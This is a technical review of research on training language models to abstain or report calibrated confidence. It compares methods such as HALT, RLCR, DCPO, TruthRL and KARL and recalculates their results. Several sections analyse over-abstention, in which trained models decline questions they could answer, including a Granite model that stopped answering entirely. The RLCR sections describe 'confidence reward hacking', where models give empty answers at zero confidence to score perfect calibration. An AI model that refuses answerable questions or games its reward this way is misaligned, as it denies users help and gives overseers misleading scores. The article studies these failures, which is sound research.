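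Zhu and colleagues measured this change by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the questions it already answered most correctly and confidently. This should add few new facts, but it raised the model's success rate on 69% of the MMLU questions where the rate had been below 50%. The increases varied in size, so the model still did not usually answer all of these questions correctly. If such a question is labeled "I don't know", training penalizes a correct answer that the model has just become able to give. The model may then also learn to decline similar questions that it could answer.

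Their method, CRaFT, starts with this trial run and discards questions that were marked for declining but on which the model improved. It also uses the model's certainty to choose among the remaining examples, so that similar questions are less likely to get opposite labels.

The trial run shows that labels go stale, but the evidence that stale labels cause most over-abstention is weaker. When Zhu and colleagues added only the filter for stale labels to plain relabeling, the share of right answers fell in all eight combinations of two models and four test sets. The filter mostly made the models decline more often. One possible reason is that the relabeled training sets always contained four examples of declining for each example of answering, so another "I don't know" replaced each stale example that was discarded.

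*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) tries to avoid both too much and too little abstention by basing the labels on the model's internal beliefs.

New domains add a further problem. Each label records how the untuned model did on one question, and the trained model has to turn many such labels into a rule for questions it has never seen. Zhu and colleagues measure whether the rule is useful with a score:

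right − wrong × (right before training ÷ wrong before training)

A model that declined questions at random would score 0. After plain relabeling on trivia questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 18.8 on other questions from the same collection, but −0.1 on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. It declined 57% of those questions. Its right answers fell from 40.3% to 17.2% of the total and its wrong answers from 59.7% to 25.6%, so its precision (the share of its answers that were right) stayed at 40%.

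Fine-tuning itself caused part of this loss. Training on the trivia questions with no relabeled examples reduced correct answers on Natural Questions to 21.0%. CRaFT raised the score only to 0.4. The failure is not universal, since the older Llama 2 model scored 4.7 after plain relabeling, and both models transferred better to a new set of multiple-choice questions.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) measured transfer in systems that answer using retrieved documents by testing two Trust-Align models, which had learned to abstain whenever the documents did not contain the answer. This rule was too strict for DeclineCraft, which also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. The 3-billion-parameter model declined 89.3% of the questions it should have declined, up from 35.7% for its untuned version. However, it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions and the 7-billion-parameter model only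 42.7%, while every other configuration attempted at least 78.7%. *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning for abstention moved models along the existing trade-off without improving it. The models learned a rule about documents, so the result shows that learned abstention can transfer badly but does not test stale labels.

### Keeping the correct part of an answer

An all-or-nothing label works poorly for a biography or a long calculation, where a model may get most of the content right. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) labels parts of responses instead. HALT first prompts the base model with four worked examples to write its own response to a training question, then splits that response into fragments. A specialized language model extracts factual statements from biographies, and Llama3-405B divides mathematical solutions into steps. HALT splits medical answers at full stops and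 programs at line ends.

Llama3-405B also judges the fragments by comparing them with the relevant Wikipedia article or a worked solution. The researchers checked 300 responses per domain by hand and found that it misjudged on average 0.27 of about 10 statements in a biography and 1.14 of about 8 lines in a program.

HALT handles wrong fragments differently depending on the type of response. Statements in a biography can be true or false independently, so HALT removes the false ones and keeps the rest. If none are true, it replaces the whole response with "Unsure from here". In mathematics, medicine and coding, each step builds on earlier ones, so HALT replaces the first wrong step and everything after it with "Unsure from here". It then fine-tunes the base model on these edited versions of the model's own responses.

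HALT sets the level of caution with a number, α. It samples several responses to each question, ranks them from least to most accurate, and edits the one whose position in the ranking is α times the number of responses. With five responses and α = 0.4, that is the second-worst. A mathematical solution then stays complete only if at least four of the five contained no errors. One training question is about what fraction of a rectangle a triangle with the same base and height occupies. At α = 0.4, the example response gives the triangle's area and stops with "Unsure from here". At α = 0.8, it continues to the answer, one half. Each value of α requires training a separate model.

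At the strictest setting, 0.4, the researchers trained one Llama3-70B model on equal parts of all four domains. Correctness, the share of the model's fragments that were correct, averaged 87%, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. Completeness, the number of correct fragments as a share of those needed for a full answer, averaged 25%. This was 53% of what ordinary fine-tuning achieved, which implies about 47% completeness for the ordinary model.

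If these averages can be treated as totals, for every 100 fragments that full answers required, the ordinary model gave about 47 right ones and 45 wrong ones. The HALT model gave about 25 right and 4 wrong, which is roughly 41 fewer wrong fragments and 22 fewer right ones.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the missing fragments matter. One way to weigh them is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness. For Llama3-70B models trained separately on each domain, HALT raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.33 on biographies, left it at 0.68 in mathematics, and lowered it from 0.44 to 0.41 in coding. All-or-nothing abstention scored much lower than HALT, with 0.53 in mathematics and 0.19 in coding. But F1 gives credit for correct steps in an unfinished solution, and these may be of little use to somebody who needs the final answer.

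### Wrong or merely withheld?

Some content is missing from HALT's responses because the base model never had it. The biographies were often about little-known people, and only 31% of the statements the base Llama3-70B wrote about them were correct. When the researchers measured completeness against what the base model got right instead of a full answer, HALT's F1 score on biographies rose from 0.33 to 0.68.

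The 22 right fragments differ because the ordinary model did produce them. A variant of HALT suggests that training makes a model withhold such content without erasing it. The variant keeps the whole response in the training example but marks the first wrong step and everything after it as "Uncertain". When the researchers ignored the markers, a Llama3-70B model trained this way gave answers about as complete as those of an ordinarily fine-tuned one. Removing the marked parts raised correctness about as much as standard HALT did. The test covered mathematics, medicine and coding at α = 0.6. It used a separately trained model, so it did not test what the strict model would produce if forced to answer. But it shows that a model can learn where it is likely to go wrong and still give the full answer.

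The choice of filter also affects how much true content is removed. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) started from human-written responses and removed the claims that the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, did not know. Its method, Recall Rewrite, turns each claim into five questions and samples two answers to each. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. Another language model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims. An earlier method, UNIT-cut, instead keeps claims to which the base model assigns a high enough probability.

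The researchers trained a model on each version of the data and asked it about 500 varied subjects in WildHalu and 500 people in a biography test. The counts of false claims below are calculated from the paper's percentages and include any claim judged unsupported in fact-checking.

| Training data | WildHalu: true | WildHalu: false | Biographies: true | Biographies: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
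| Original responses | 8,059 | about 2,500 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| UNIT-cut | 8,111 | about 1,900 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | about 1,200 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

On biographies, Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 false claims and 2,500 true ones, partly by declining to write about 252 of the 500 people. On WildHalu, it removed more true claims (1,900) than false ones (1,300). Becker and colleagues found that the model almost always declined subjects about which the ordinary model made things up, although on WildHalu it also declined some well-known ones. UNIT-cut removed fewer false claims but kept almost exactly as many true ones as ordinary training, so by these counts it is very close to a Pareto improvement.

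## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

A developer who edits the training data has to decide before training how cautious the model should be. Another approach leaves that decision to the user. The model answers every question and gives a probability, q, that its answer is right, and the user can disregard answers whose q is too low. This works only if training rewards accurate values of q without making the answers worse.

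Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a small change to RLVR that they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally q. Its reward is

correctness − (correctness − q)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score for a single answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses 0.01.

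### Why accurate reports earn the most

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². (*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses the same reward in this expanded form.) If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

The model chooses which q to report, and the last term is smallest when q = p. Suppose p is 0.6. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27, while reporting 0.6 gives the full 0.36.

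If the model accurately reports the probability p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p², so it still gains by finding a better answer. Replacing an answer that has a 60% chance of being right with one that has a 70% chance raises the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.49.

### Why the squared error is not enough on its own

Without the correctness term, an accurate report earns −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.24 when p is 0.6. A deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 earns 0, the highest possible score. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model already trained with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's accuracy fell from 63% to 0%. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its ECE was also 0, a perfect score.

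In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards permit it. Adding a correctness term prevents it only if the term is large enough relative to the squared error. If the squared error counts k times as much as in RLCR, an accurate report has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p). With k = 2, this is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher expected reward on every question the model would probably get wrong. The reward prevents this for k up to 1, the value RLCR uses.

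The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. When it replaces the squared error in RLCR, an accurate report earns less than 0 if p is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time and got nothing right. With the squared error, it was right 34.4% of the time and its ECE was 0.02.

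A reward that permits hacking doesn't always produce it. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for standard RLCR. Tan and colleagues did find hacking on practical datasets, but only on some questions, so an average accuracy score could easily miss it.

### RLCR compared with ordinary RLVR

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of problems. The first set contained 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one relevant paragraph from a third of these questions and both relevant paragraphs from another third, so that the model would often be unsure. The second set contained 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested each model on the kind of question it was trained on and on five or six datasets of other kinds.

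| Training set | Model | Accuracy, same kind | ECE | Accuracy, other kinds | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

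On familiar questions, RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The HotpotQA test had 1,000 questions, so a gap of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. On other kinds of question, RLCR's calibration error was roughly half of RLVR's, but its ECE was still large, at above 0.2. RLCR's accuracy on these questions was 2.3 points higher than RLVR's in one case and 1.6 points lower in the other. The HotpotQA experiment gave similar results with two other models, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On familiar questions, their accuracy with RLCR was within a point of their accuracy with RLVR.

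The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLVR, because that model never learned to state its confidence. The researchers got a confidence score by asking for one after its answer. When they also told it to analyze its uncertainty first, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

A developer can also leave the RLVR model unchanged and train a second model to predict whether its answers are right. This cannot reduce accuracy, since the answers stay the same. After training on HotpotQA, such a classifier had an ECE of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on other kinds. After mathematics training, it separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR on familiar problems (an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67) but worse on other subjects (0.55 compared with 0.60). Its main drawback is the extra computation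 needed to run a second 7-billion-parameter model.

One version of RLCR did seem to lose capability. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, to make its analyses of mathematics problems more specific. Its accuracy on other subjects was then 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without this step. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding an instruction not to do this on questions unrelated to mathematics raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the apparent loss was therefore a formatting habit, which would have looked like lost skill on a forced-answer test.

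### Harder problems

The results are less favorable on difficult mathematics. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, used RLCR to train Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems. They tracked its results on AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. Accuracy peaked around step 400 of 1,000 and then fell, while the Brier score generally kept improving.

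A model's Brier score can improve while it gets fewer answers right. If its stated confidence is accurate, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where p is its chance of success. This improves from 0.16 to 0.09 when p drops from 20% to 10%. But RLCR's full reward falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so it does not favor the decline. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA run, correctness and calibration improved together throughout. The two studies differ in models, problems and length of training, and neither establishes why accuracy fell in one and not the other.

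One possible reason is the reward itself. At a given confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, whereas under ordinary RLVR the difference is always 1. The difference under RLCR is therefore 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. Better answers always raise the expected reward, but RLCR gives the model little incentive to improve on problems it rarely solves. Arora and colleagues also report that a model trained on these problems wrote only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so a right answer never earned it more than 0.4 extra.

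Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also found that RLCR reduced accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several methods and tested it on five sets of competition-style problems. The last row shows their own method, DCPO. The ECE in the first row comes from the model's token probabilities, while the ECE in the other rows comes from stated confidence.

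| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average accuracy, five sets | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, no stated confidence | 42.5% | 29.2% | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 40.0% | 28.3% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 24.1% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 28.3% | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR's average is 3.9 points below the ordinary RLVR model's, but the RLVR model itself loses 3.0 points when it has to state its confidence, so only the remaining 0.9 points can be attributed to the calibration reward. The untrained model also loses 2.6 points when it has to state its confidence.

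That small average combines gains and losses. Compared with RLVR with stated confidence, RLCR scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on the three easier sets but 7.2 and 4.2 points lower on the two AIME sets. The pattern was similar in programming, where RLCR scored 5.3 points lower on a difficult test (26.7% versus 32.0%) and 1.3 points lower on an easy one. This fits the explanation that RLCR neglects problems with a low chance of success, although 7.2 points on AIME is only about two problems.

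### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. They prove that, in an overconfident model, the direction that raises accuracy points partly against the one that reduces calibration error. Their proof assumes that responses with higher confidence are more often right. Under this assumption, making right responses more likely raises average confidence, which is already too high.

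However, the proof assumes that accuracy stays fixed as calibration error is reduced. Suppose a model is right half the time, with 95% confidence in its right answers and 85% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 90%, which is 40 points too high. If it learns to be right 60% of the time at the same confidence levels, its average confidence rises to 91%, but the gap shrinks to 31 points, so higher accuracy improves calibration. The conflict therefore applies to methods that treat the success rate as a fixed target, and the case for separate training depends mainly on experiments.

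DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) rewards the reasoning and answer tokens of each response only for correctness, and the confidence tokens for being close to a target. The target combines the result of that answer with the success rate of all eight answers sampled for the question. If two of the eight are right and the two components count equally, the target is 62.5% for a right answer and 12.5% for a wrong one. Including the shared success rate makes the target less random, and including the individual result teaches the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

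In the main comparison, DCPO matched the accuracy of RLVR without stated confidence and was slightly better calibrated than RLCR. The most direct evidence that separation helps comes from a test in which Ma and colleagues removed only the separation. Average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

One weakness of DCPO is that it penalizes the absolute gap between q and the target, which, as Tan and colleagues point out, is not a proper scoring rule. In the example above, a model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones should report 25%, but it would get the highest reward by reporting 12.5%.

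Separate rewards also do not fully protect the accuracy of answers, because the answer and the confidence depend on the same weights. Accuracy fell to 56.3% when Ma and colleagues trained the confidence on responses that the current model had not written. Damani and colleagues instead separated the training into stages, finishing RLVR first and then applying the squared error only to the analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, barely better than chance, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that a finished RLVR model may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other.

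Another problem is that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model actually writes, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model always writes 90% on a question that it gets right 30% of the time, training can't reinforce 30%, even though it would earn more on average. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) avoids this by reading q from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which training can adjust directly. It then gives confident mistakes and unexpected successes more weight when training the answers. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming, which suggests that confidence can help train the answers if used in the right way.

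Some evidence also helps explain why calibration need not disturb reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* found that the pre-trained model already had the information needed for accurate confidence, and that training mostly changed how the late layers turned it into a stated number. Luo and colleagues found something similar when they compared a post-trained model with its base version. On questions where both chose the same answer, the two models' predictions were similar at every layer, and the main difference was the post-trained model's inflated confidence at the end.

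### Calibration as accurate random sampling

"Calibration" can also mean that a model's outputs follow a requested probability distribution. If many users ask for a random number from 1 to 10, each number should come up about a tenth of the time, but language models tend to favor a few. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with a method called Calibration Fine-Tuning, which they applied to 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters.

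The models had to generate single random numbers from 24 families of distributions, such as the normal distribution with various means and widths. One version of the method trains on numbers drawn from the requested distribution. The other calculates the correct probability of every next token. For a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 20, written digit by digit, the first digit should be 1 with a probability of 11/20, because 11 of the 20 numbers begin with 1. After that 1, the number should end with a probability of 1/11.

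Both versions reduced the distance between the models' samples and the requested distributions by a median factor of two to four, including on 12 families absent from training. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city. Their ability to predict ordinary text changed little, but some models lost accuracy on other tasks, especially arithmetic reasoning, by amounts that varied between models. Each of the five capability tests had only 100 questions, so small changes mean little. The training examples consisted of a number with no reasoning, which might have encouraged the models to skip the steps that arithmetic problems need.

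These results do not show whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model could produce perfectly random numbers from 1 to 10 and still state 95% confidence in a false date. The two kinds of calibration can also require different behavior, since varied answers help a user who wants a random city but harm one who wants the capital of Belize.

### From confidence to abstention

Once a model reports a useful confidence q, abstention needs no further training. The user or developer sets a threshold, and the software shows an answer only if q reaches it. Arora and colleagues used RLCR this way as a baseline for a method that trains abstention directly.

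Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 100 questions, 40 of them with 90% confidence, 30 with 60% and 30 with 20%. On average, it gets 36, 18 and 6 of them right. The threshold determines how many of these answers the user sees.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | 54 | 16 | 30 |
| 80% | 36 | 4 | 60 |

One model can therefore serve users who want different levels of caution, whereas HALT needed a separately trained model for each level. This kind of abstention also preserves the model's knowledge, because the answers that the software hides remain available.

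RLCR suits this use because its reward covers every threshold. Suppose the model answers whenever q is above τ, the threshold in the scoring rule described earlier. RLCR's reward then equals twice the model's average score under that rule over all values of τ from 0 to 1. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that every reward that resists hacking is a weighted average of such scores across thresholds, sometimes with a fixed bonus for being right. Changing the weights changes which mistakes in q are penalized most. In their experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less confident models, and vice versa.

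How well a threshold works depends on how accurate the confidence values are. RLCR's ECE was above 0.2 on unfamiliar kinds of question, so answers that pass an 80% threshold may be right much less than 80% of the time. A developer with some labeled questions from the new domain can choose a threshold that gives the desired precision, but only if right answers tend to have a higher q than wrong ones. The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.68 on unfamiliar kinds of question, so raising the threshold would remove many right answers along with the wrong ones.

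The model must also use a range of confidence values. The model that wrote only 0, 0.1 and 0.2 would decline everything at any threshold above 20%. By contrast, Damani and colleagues' RLVR model gave 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset. It therefore looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge where it was right about 90% of the time, but a threshold could do little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

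## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

With a confidence threshold, the user's software determines when to decline to answer. Training can also teach the model to make that decision itself, by giving "I don't know" its own reward. Unlike ordinary RLVR, this three-way reward (for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers) scores a wrong answer below an abstention. It applies during training the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to impose.

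### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

This beats the 0 for abstaining only if

p > L/(1 + L)

This is the scoring rule described earlier, with the threshold τ = L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 0% for ordinary RLVR, which has L = 0.

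Another common scale gives 1 for a right answer, c for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is then p, so the threshold is c. This is the same rule rescaled, because adding L to the rewards 1, 0 and −L and dividing by 1 + L turns them into 1, L/(1 + L) and 0. A third scale gives 1, r and −1, and its threshold is (1 + r)/2.

| Threshold | L, if abstaining earns 0 | c, if a wrong answer earns 0 | r, if a wrong answer loses 1 |
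|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The rule goes back to Chow's work on classifiers, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the cost-based version, which minimizes the expected loss.

A perfect learner declines a question only when its chance of being right is below the threshold. In the earlier example, the model had a 90% chance of being right on 40 questions, a 60% chance on 30 and a 20% chance on 30. With L = 1, it should decline only the last 30, which loses 6 right answers and avoids 24 wrong ones. With L = 3, it should also decline the 60% questions.

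Now suppose that L = 1 and the model mistakes 20 of the 90% questions for 20% questions, and 20 of the 20% questions for 90% questions. It still declines 30 questions, but it gives up 20 right answers to avoid 10 wrong ones, so it would have scored better by answering everything. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes the general point that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

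This suggests a rough test for the experiments below. We can compare a model rewarded for abstaining with a version trained without that reward, and calculate what share of the missing answers were right. If the share is above the threshold, the rewarded model either declines questions it should answer or has lost the ability to answer them. A share below the threshold is weaker evidence, because good and bad abstentions can average out and separate training runs differ in other ways.

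### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the simplest version, with L = 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and had another language model judge the answers.

Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The average is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention scores 0, so it is above average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The 50% threshold applies to each question separately, and nobody has to label in advance which questions the model knows. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, so the equivalent scales in the table above have the same effect in training.

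For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including declining to answer. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, averaged over CRAG and three other sets of questions. The models declined to answer the rest.

| Model | Untrained: right / wrong | Two-way reward: right / wrong | Three-way reward: right / wrong |
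|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with retrieved documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen, with retrieved documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

Whether this counts as a trade-off depends on the baseline. Compared with the untrained model, the first row looks like a Pareto improvement, with more right answers and far fewer wrong ones. The same model trained with the two-way reward is a fairer baseline, and it gave 7.8 points more right answers. Across the four rows, the reward for abstaining reduced right answers by 6 to 10 points and wrong answers by 29 to 58 points, compared with the two-way reward. Only 12% to 23% of the missing answers were right, well below the 50% threshold.

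Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward for a wrong answer at −1. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they measure balance as right answers minus wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains the model to maximize. If each wrong answer loses three points, the scores are −23.0, −1.6 and 3.1, and the reward of 0.5 scores highest. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 3.6, so 63% of the newly declined answers were right. Even a perfect learner would lose many right answers this way, because it would give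 up those with a 50% to 75% chance of being right.

Other results from the paper suggest that the training made models withhold answers rather than damaging their skills. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the three-way Llama model answered 84.6% of questions correctly, compared with 83.0% before training, and declined only 2.7%. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, average wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while right answers stayed at about 51%. Wei and colleagues also report that the smaller Llama model declined 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. But there were almost no right answers to lose on those questions, so this result can't show whether the model declines too often.

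### A medical exam and a mathematics test

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of reward to two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. It used four-option questions from medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. The reward for a wrong answer was always −1. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points are not meaningful.

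| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row matches Chow's rule. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a threshold of 25% abstaining is never better on average than guessing, and neither model abstained.

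The models in the lower rows probably behaved differently because their accuracy before training differed. If a model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, its best estimate for every question is its average accuracy, so it should answer everything while the threshold is below that average and nothing once the threshold is above it. Granite got 46.8% right before training, and its behavior changed abruptly between thresholds of 37.5% and 50%. Qwen got 67.5% right, above all four thresholds, and its behavior changed gradually. However, Granite could tell its good answers from its bad ones to some extent, since 71% of its few answers at a threshold of 50% were right. The dynamics of training can also push a model into refusing everything.

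The abstract recommends abstention rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 for multiple-choice tasks and reports no severe loss of accuracy. That claim is debatable for Qwen, which lost nearly 20 points at the top of the range, and wrong for Granite, which stopped answering altogether. A developer who copies a reward value from another model's experiment could get a very different result.

On MATH, a set of harder problems without answer options, the untrained Granite model almost never abstained. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model answered every problem, getting 66% right. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching the model to abstain first, by fine-tuning it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, this model got 35% of the problems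 right, got 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%.

They describe this as halving the wrong answers for a loss of about 10 points, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the model's right answers fell by 31 points and its wrong answers by 8. About 79% of the answers it stopped giving were therefore right, although this reward favors declining only when the chance of being right is below 25%. A model trained on random labels learns how often to decline, but not which questions to decline.

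### Fitting the reward to each question

A fixed reward for saying "I don't know" can work even when questions vary in difficulty, because the model can compare its chance of answering each question correctly with the threshold. In practice, models learn this comparison imperfectly, and several methods try to help by varying the reward by question.

Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to every training question before training began. If none was right, the model received a reward of 1 instead of 0 for abstaining on that question. The average score, right answers minus wrong ones, fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to labels that become outdated as the model improves, which is also a problem with supervised refusal data.

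*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids stale labels by using the responses that GRPO samples during training to judge whether the model can answer a question. A question counts as answerable if at least one response in the group is right. A wrong answer always gets a reward of −1, while an abstention gets −1 if the question is answerable and +1 if it isn't. The first stage of training uses this reward for half of the questions and an ordinary two-way reward for the other half, so that the model doesn't learn to abstain before it has learned to answer. The second stage uses the new reward for all questions.

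This reward also lowers the threshold for answering. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses and the model rarely abstains. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average. An abstention earns 1 only if the other seven responses are all wrong, so it earns 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1 on average. Answering is better once p exceeds about 20%, compared with 50% under TruthRL's reward. Some of KARL's extra right answers may come from this lower threshold rather than from better judgment.

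Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions and reran TruthRL's fixed reward under the same conditions. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and BioASQ tests biomedical knowledge. The model answered from memory. Each cell gives the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Test set | Untrained | Two-way reward | Fixed three-way reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7 / 55.3 | 56.3 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 |
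| TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 |
| BioASQ | 55.8 / 43.9 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 |

The last two columns are good evidence that the fixed reward made the model abstain too often. On BioASQ, the KARL model gave 18.7 points more right answers than the fixed-reward model and only 5.5 points more wrong ones, so 77% of the additional answers were right, compared with 74% on TriviaQA and 60% on Natural Questions. A perfect learner with a threshold of 50% would have given most of these answers. The fixed reward also made the model more cautious on reasoning problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the Llama model declined 28.1% of the problems after training on factual questions, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, it declined 11.3% and got 62.5% right.

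The fixed reward did much less harm in Wei and colleagues' own run. The same Llama model, also answering Natural Questions from memory, kept its accuracy at about 44% and declined about a quarter of the questions, compared with more than half in Gao and colleagues' run. The two teams used different training questions, so the amount of over-abstention does not depend on the reward alone.

In Gao and colleagues' own breakdown, the second stage cut the share of Natural Questions that the Llama model got wrong from 31.4% to 16.7%, but it also cut the share it got right from 50.6% to 42.7%. About a third of the answers it removed were therefore right, which contradicts their claim that the stage turns wrong answers into abstentions without sacrificing accuracy.

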